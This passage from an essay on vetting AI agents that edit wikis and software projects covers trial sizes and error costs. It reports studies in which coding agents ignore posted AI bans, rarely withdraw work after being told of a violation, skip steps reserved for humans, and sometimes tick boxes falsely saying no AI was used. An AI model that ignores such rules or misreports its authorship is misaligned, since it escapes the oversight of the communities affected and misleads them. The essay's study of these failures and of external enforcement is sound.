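which is close to 3/*n*. For 300 edits, it is 0.99%. The trial puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. In 100,000 edits, that still allows about 1,000 wrong ones. If the volunteers did find one error, they would need to check 473 edits in all to reach the same conclusion.

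The calculation assumes that volunteers notice every mistake. If they miss a third, finding none in a trial of 300 only puts the error rate below about 1.5%. The sample must also be random. If the operator picks only links to one newspaper, the trial gives little evidence about links to court records.

Whether an error rate of 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. Let *N* be the number of edits, *h* the volunteer time lost to each error, and *H* the most volunteer time the community will accept losing in total. The error rate has to stay below *H*/(*Nh*), and showing that it does takes a trial of about 3*Nh*/*H* edits with no errors. The table assumes *N* = 100,000, *H* = 500 hours, and five minutes to check each trial edit.

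| Cost of one error | Highest acceptable error rate | Trial edits needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5% | 60 | 5 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 600 | 50 hours |
| 10 hours | 0.05% | 6,000 | 500 hours |

In the bottom row, the trial takes as much volunteer time as the damage it is meant to limit. Having a person check all 100,000 edits would take even longer, over 8,000 hours. It would be better to make errors quicker to fix. A wrong link that someone reverts the same day may take six minutes to fix, while one that has spread into translations may take ten hours. Small batches and easy reverts therefore reduce the size of the trial an agent needs. Approving only 10,000 edits at first would cut the trial to a tenth of its size if the community still accepted 500 hours of damage from the smaller job. If the community lowered the limit to 50 hours, the trial would stay the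 same size.

Some harms don't fit in the table. For example, a false accusation against a living person may take a minute to remove but still do lasting damage.

A trial is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave once its model changes. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) ran two OpenAI models in the same coding program, Codex, on projects that require contributors to run certain checks. Without reminders, GPT-5.3-Codex ran at least one of the required checks in 4% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 92%. Compliance rose in this case, but another update could lower it, and the operator may not choose when the model is updated.

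The approval should therefore name the exact model and its instructions. If either changes, the agent should make a new list and volunteers should check a new sample. An operator who runs a downloadable model can keep the same version for years, but a company may withdraw a model it hosts. Regular checks are useful even when no change has been announced. If the error rate rises to 5%, a random sample of 60 new edits has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

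### Do agents follow posted rules?

All this would be less necessary if agents read and obeyed a community's rules. Yang and colleagues tested whether they do, using 106 reported problems from 49 software projects with rules on AI. They asked four agents to fix the problems and prepare pull requests, without mentioning the rules. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 attempts (3.5%).

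When a project banned AI contributions, no agent refused the work. When the researchers then copied the ban into a file that the agents load automatically, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 attempts and the other three agents never did. After an agent broke the rule, the researchers told it which clause it had violated and asked it to fix its submission. The most compliant agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, withdrew its work in 7 of 30 cases, and GPT-5.5 never did.

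The agents also ignored every rule that reserved a step for a person, although there were only nine or ten attempts per agent. Yang and colleagues point out that even with no refusals in 30 attempts, the true refusal rate could be as high as 11.6%. The formula above would give 9.5% because it uses a less strict margin. But the pattern was the same for all four agents.

Rules that required extra work had better results. A single message about the missing checks led agents to run them in 90% to 100% of cases. A similar message about disclosure worked in 55% to 97% of cases. The lowest figure was for GPT-5.3-Codex, which often named the wrong company's model as the author. Some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been used.

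Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will extend their work when told to but resist undoing it, perhaps because training rewards them for finishing tasks, which is plausible but untested. The agents also had a direct request from a user, which the companies' rules rank above text on a website. Even so, an agent that took the ban seriously could have told the user about it and stopped. Newer models may do this more often.

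Many software projects now keep instructions for agents in a file usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), more than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, but the file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed it.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such files with the changes agents actually made. Agents followed 54% of the 2,053 instructions every time and 37% never, and the average compliance rate was 60%. These figures are rough, because half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and only 71% of the checking programs in a sample inspected by a researcher tested the instruction correctly. The study also left out instructions such as "run the linter" (a tool that looks for likely mistakes), because the finished code doesn't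 show whether the agent did so.

The wording of a rule also affects whether agents follow it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks, requiring a short marker comment in every function the agent added or changed. The table shows how often agents followed the rule throughout a task.

| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
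|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment" | 78% | 72% | 7% |
| "Add the comment", with a reason | 77% | 49% | 20% |
| "If you change a function, add the comment" | 64% | 36% | 1% |
| "Never change a function without the comment" | 71% | 17% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. The researchers tried only one sentence of each type, so the differences may partly reflect those particular sentences. Still, a community can't find the best wording for every visiting agent. These agents also had the rule in a file meant for them, whereas a wiki's bot policy is on a separate page that an agent may never open.

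### What the site must enforce

A community can ask agents to disclose that they are agents, cite sources and run tests, and can set up a bot to remind those that don't. The evidence suggests that many will then comply. But the community can't rely on an agent to stay away, stop when told, or wait for a person's approval. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules outside the agent, for example by requiring human review or using a check that blocks the merge.

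For the citation agent, Wikipedia could use an edit filter to reject anything its account changes outside a citation. The operator's own program is supposed to prevent such changes, but the filter would still work if she made a mistake or quietly changed the program. Wikipedia should also set the agent's speed limit and control the block. Libera.Chat's staff took a similar view of agents on their chat network. In July 2026 they reaffirmed that software should be banned if it could "wander", whatever its operator intended.

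These controls work only if the site knows that an account belongs to an agent. An undeclared agent looks like any other newcomer, so the site can restrain it only with limits that apply to all newcomers, such as a cap on a new account's edits or open pull requests. The cap should be high enough that a person correcting a few street names never notices it.

Small sites need such limits to be on by default in their software. Wiki software could block edits from strangers after a year of almost no activity, until the moderator allowed them again. That would probably have kept the agents out of DseWiki, with little disruption to a site that received about two edits a year.
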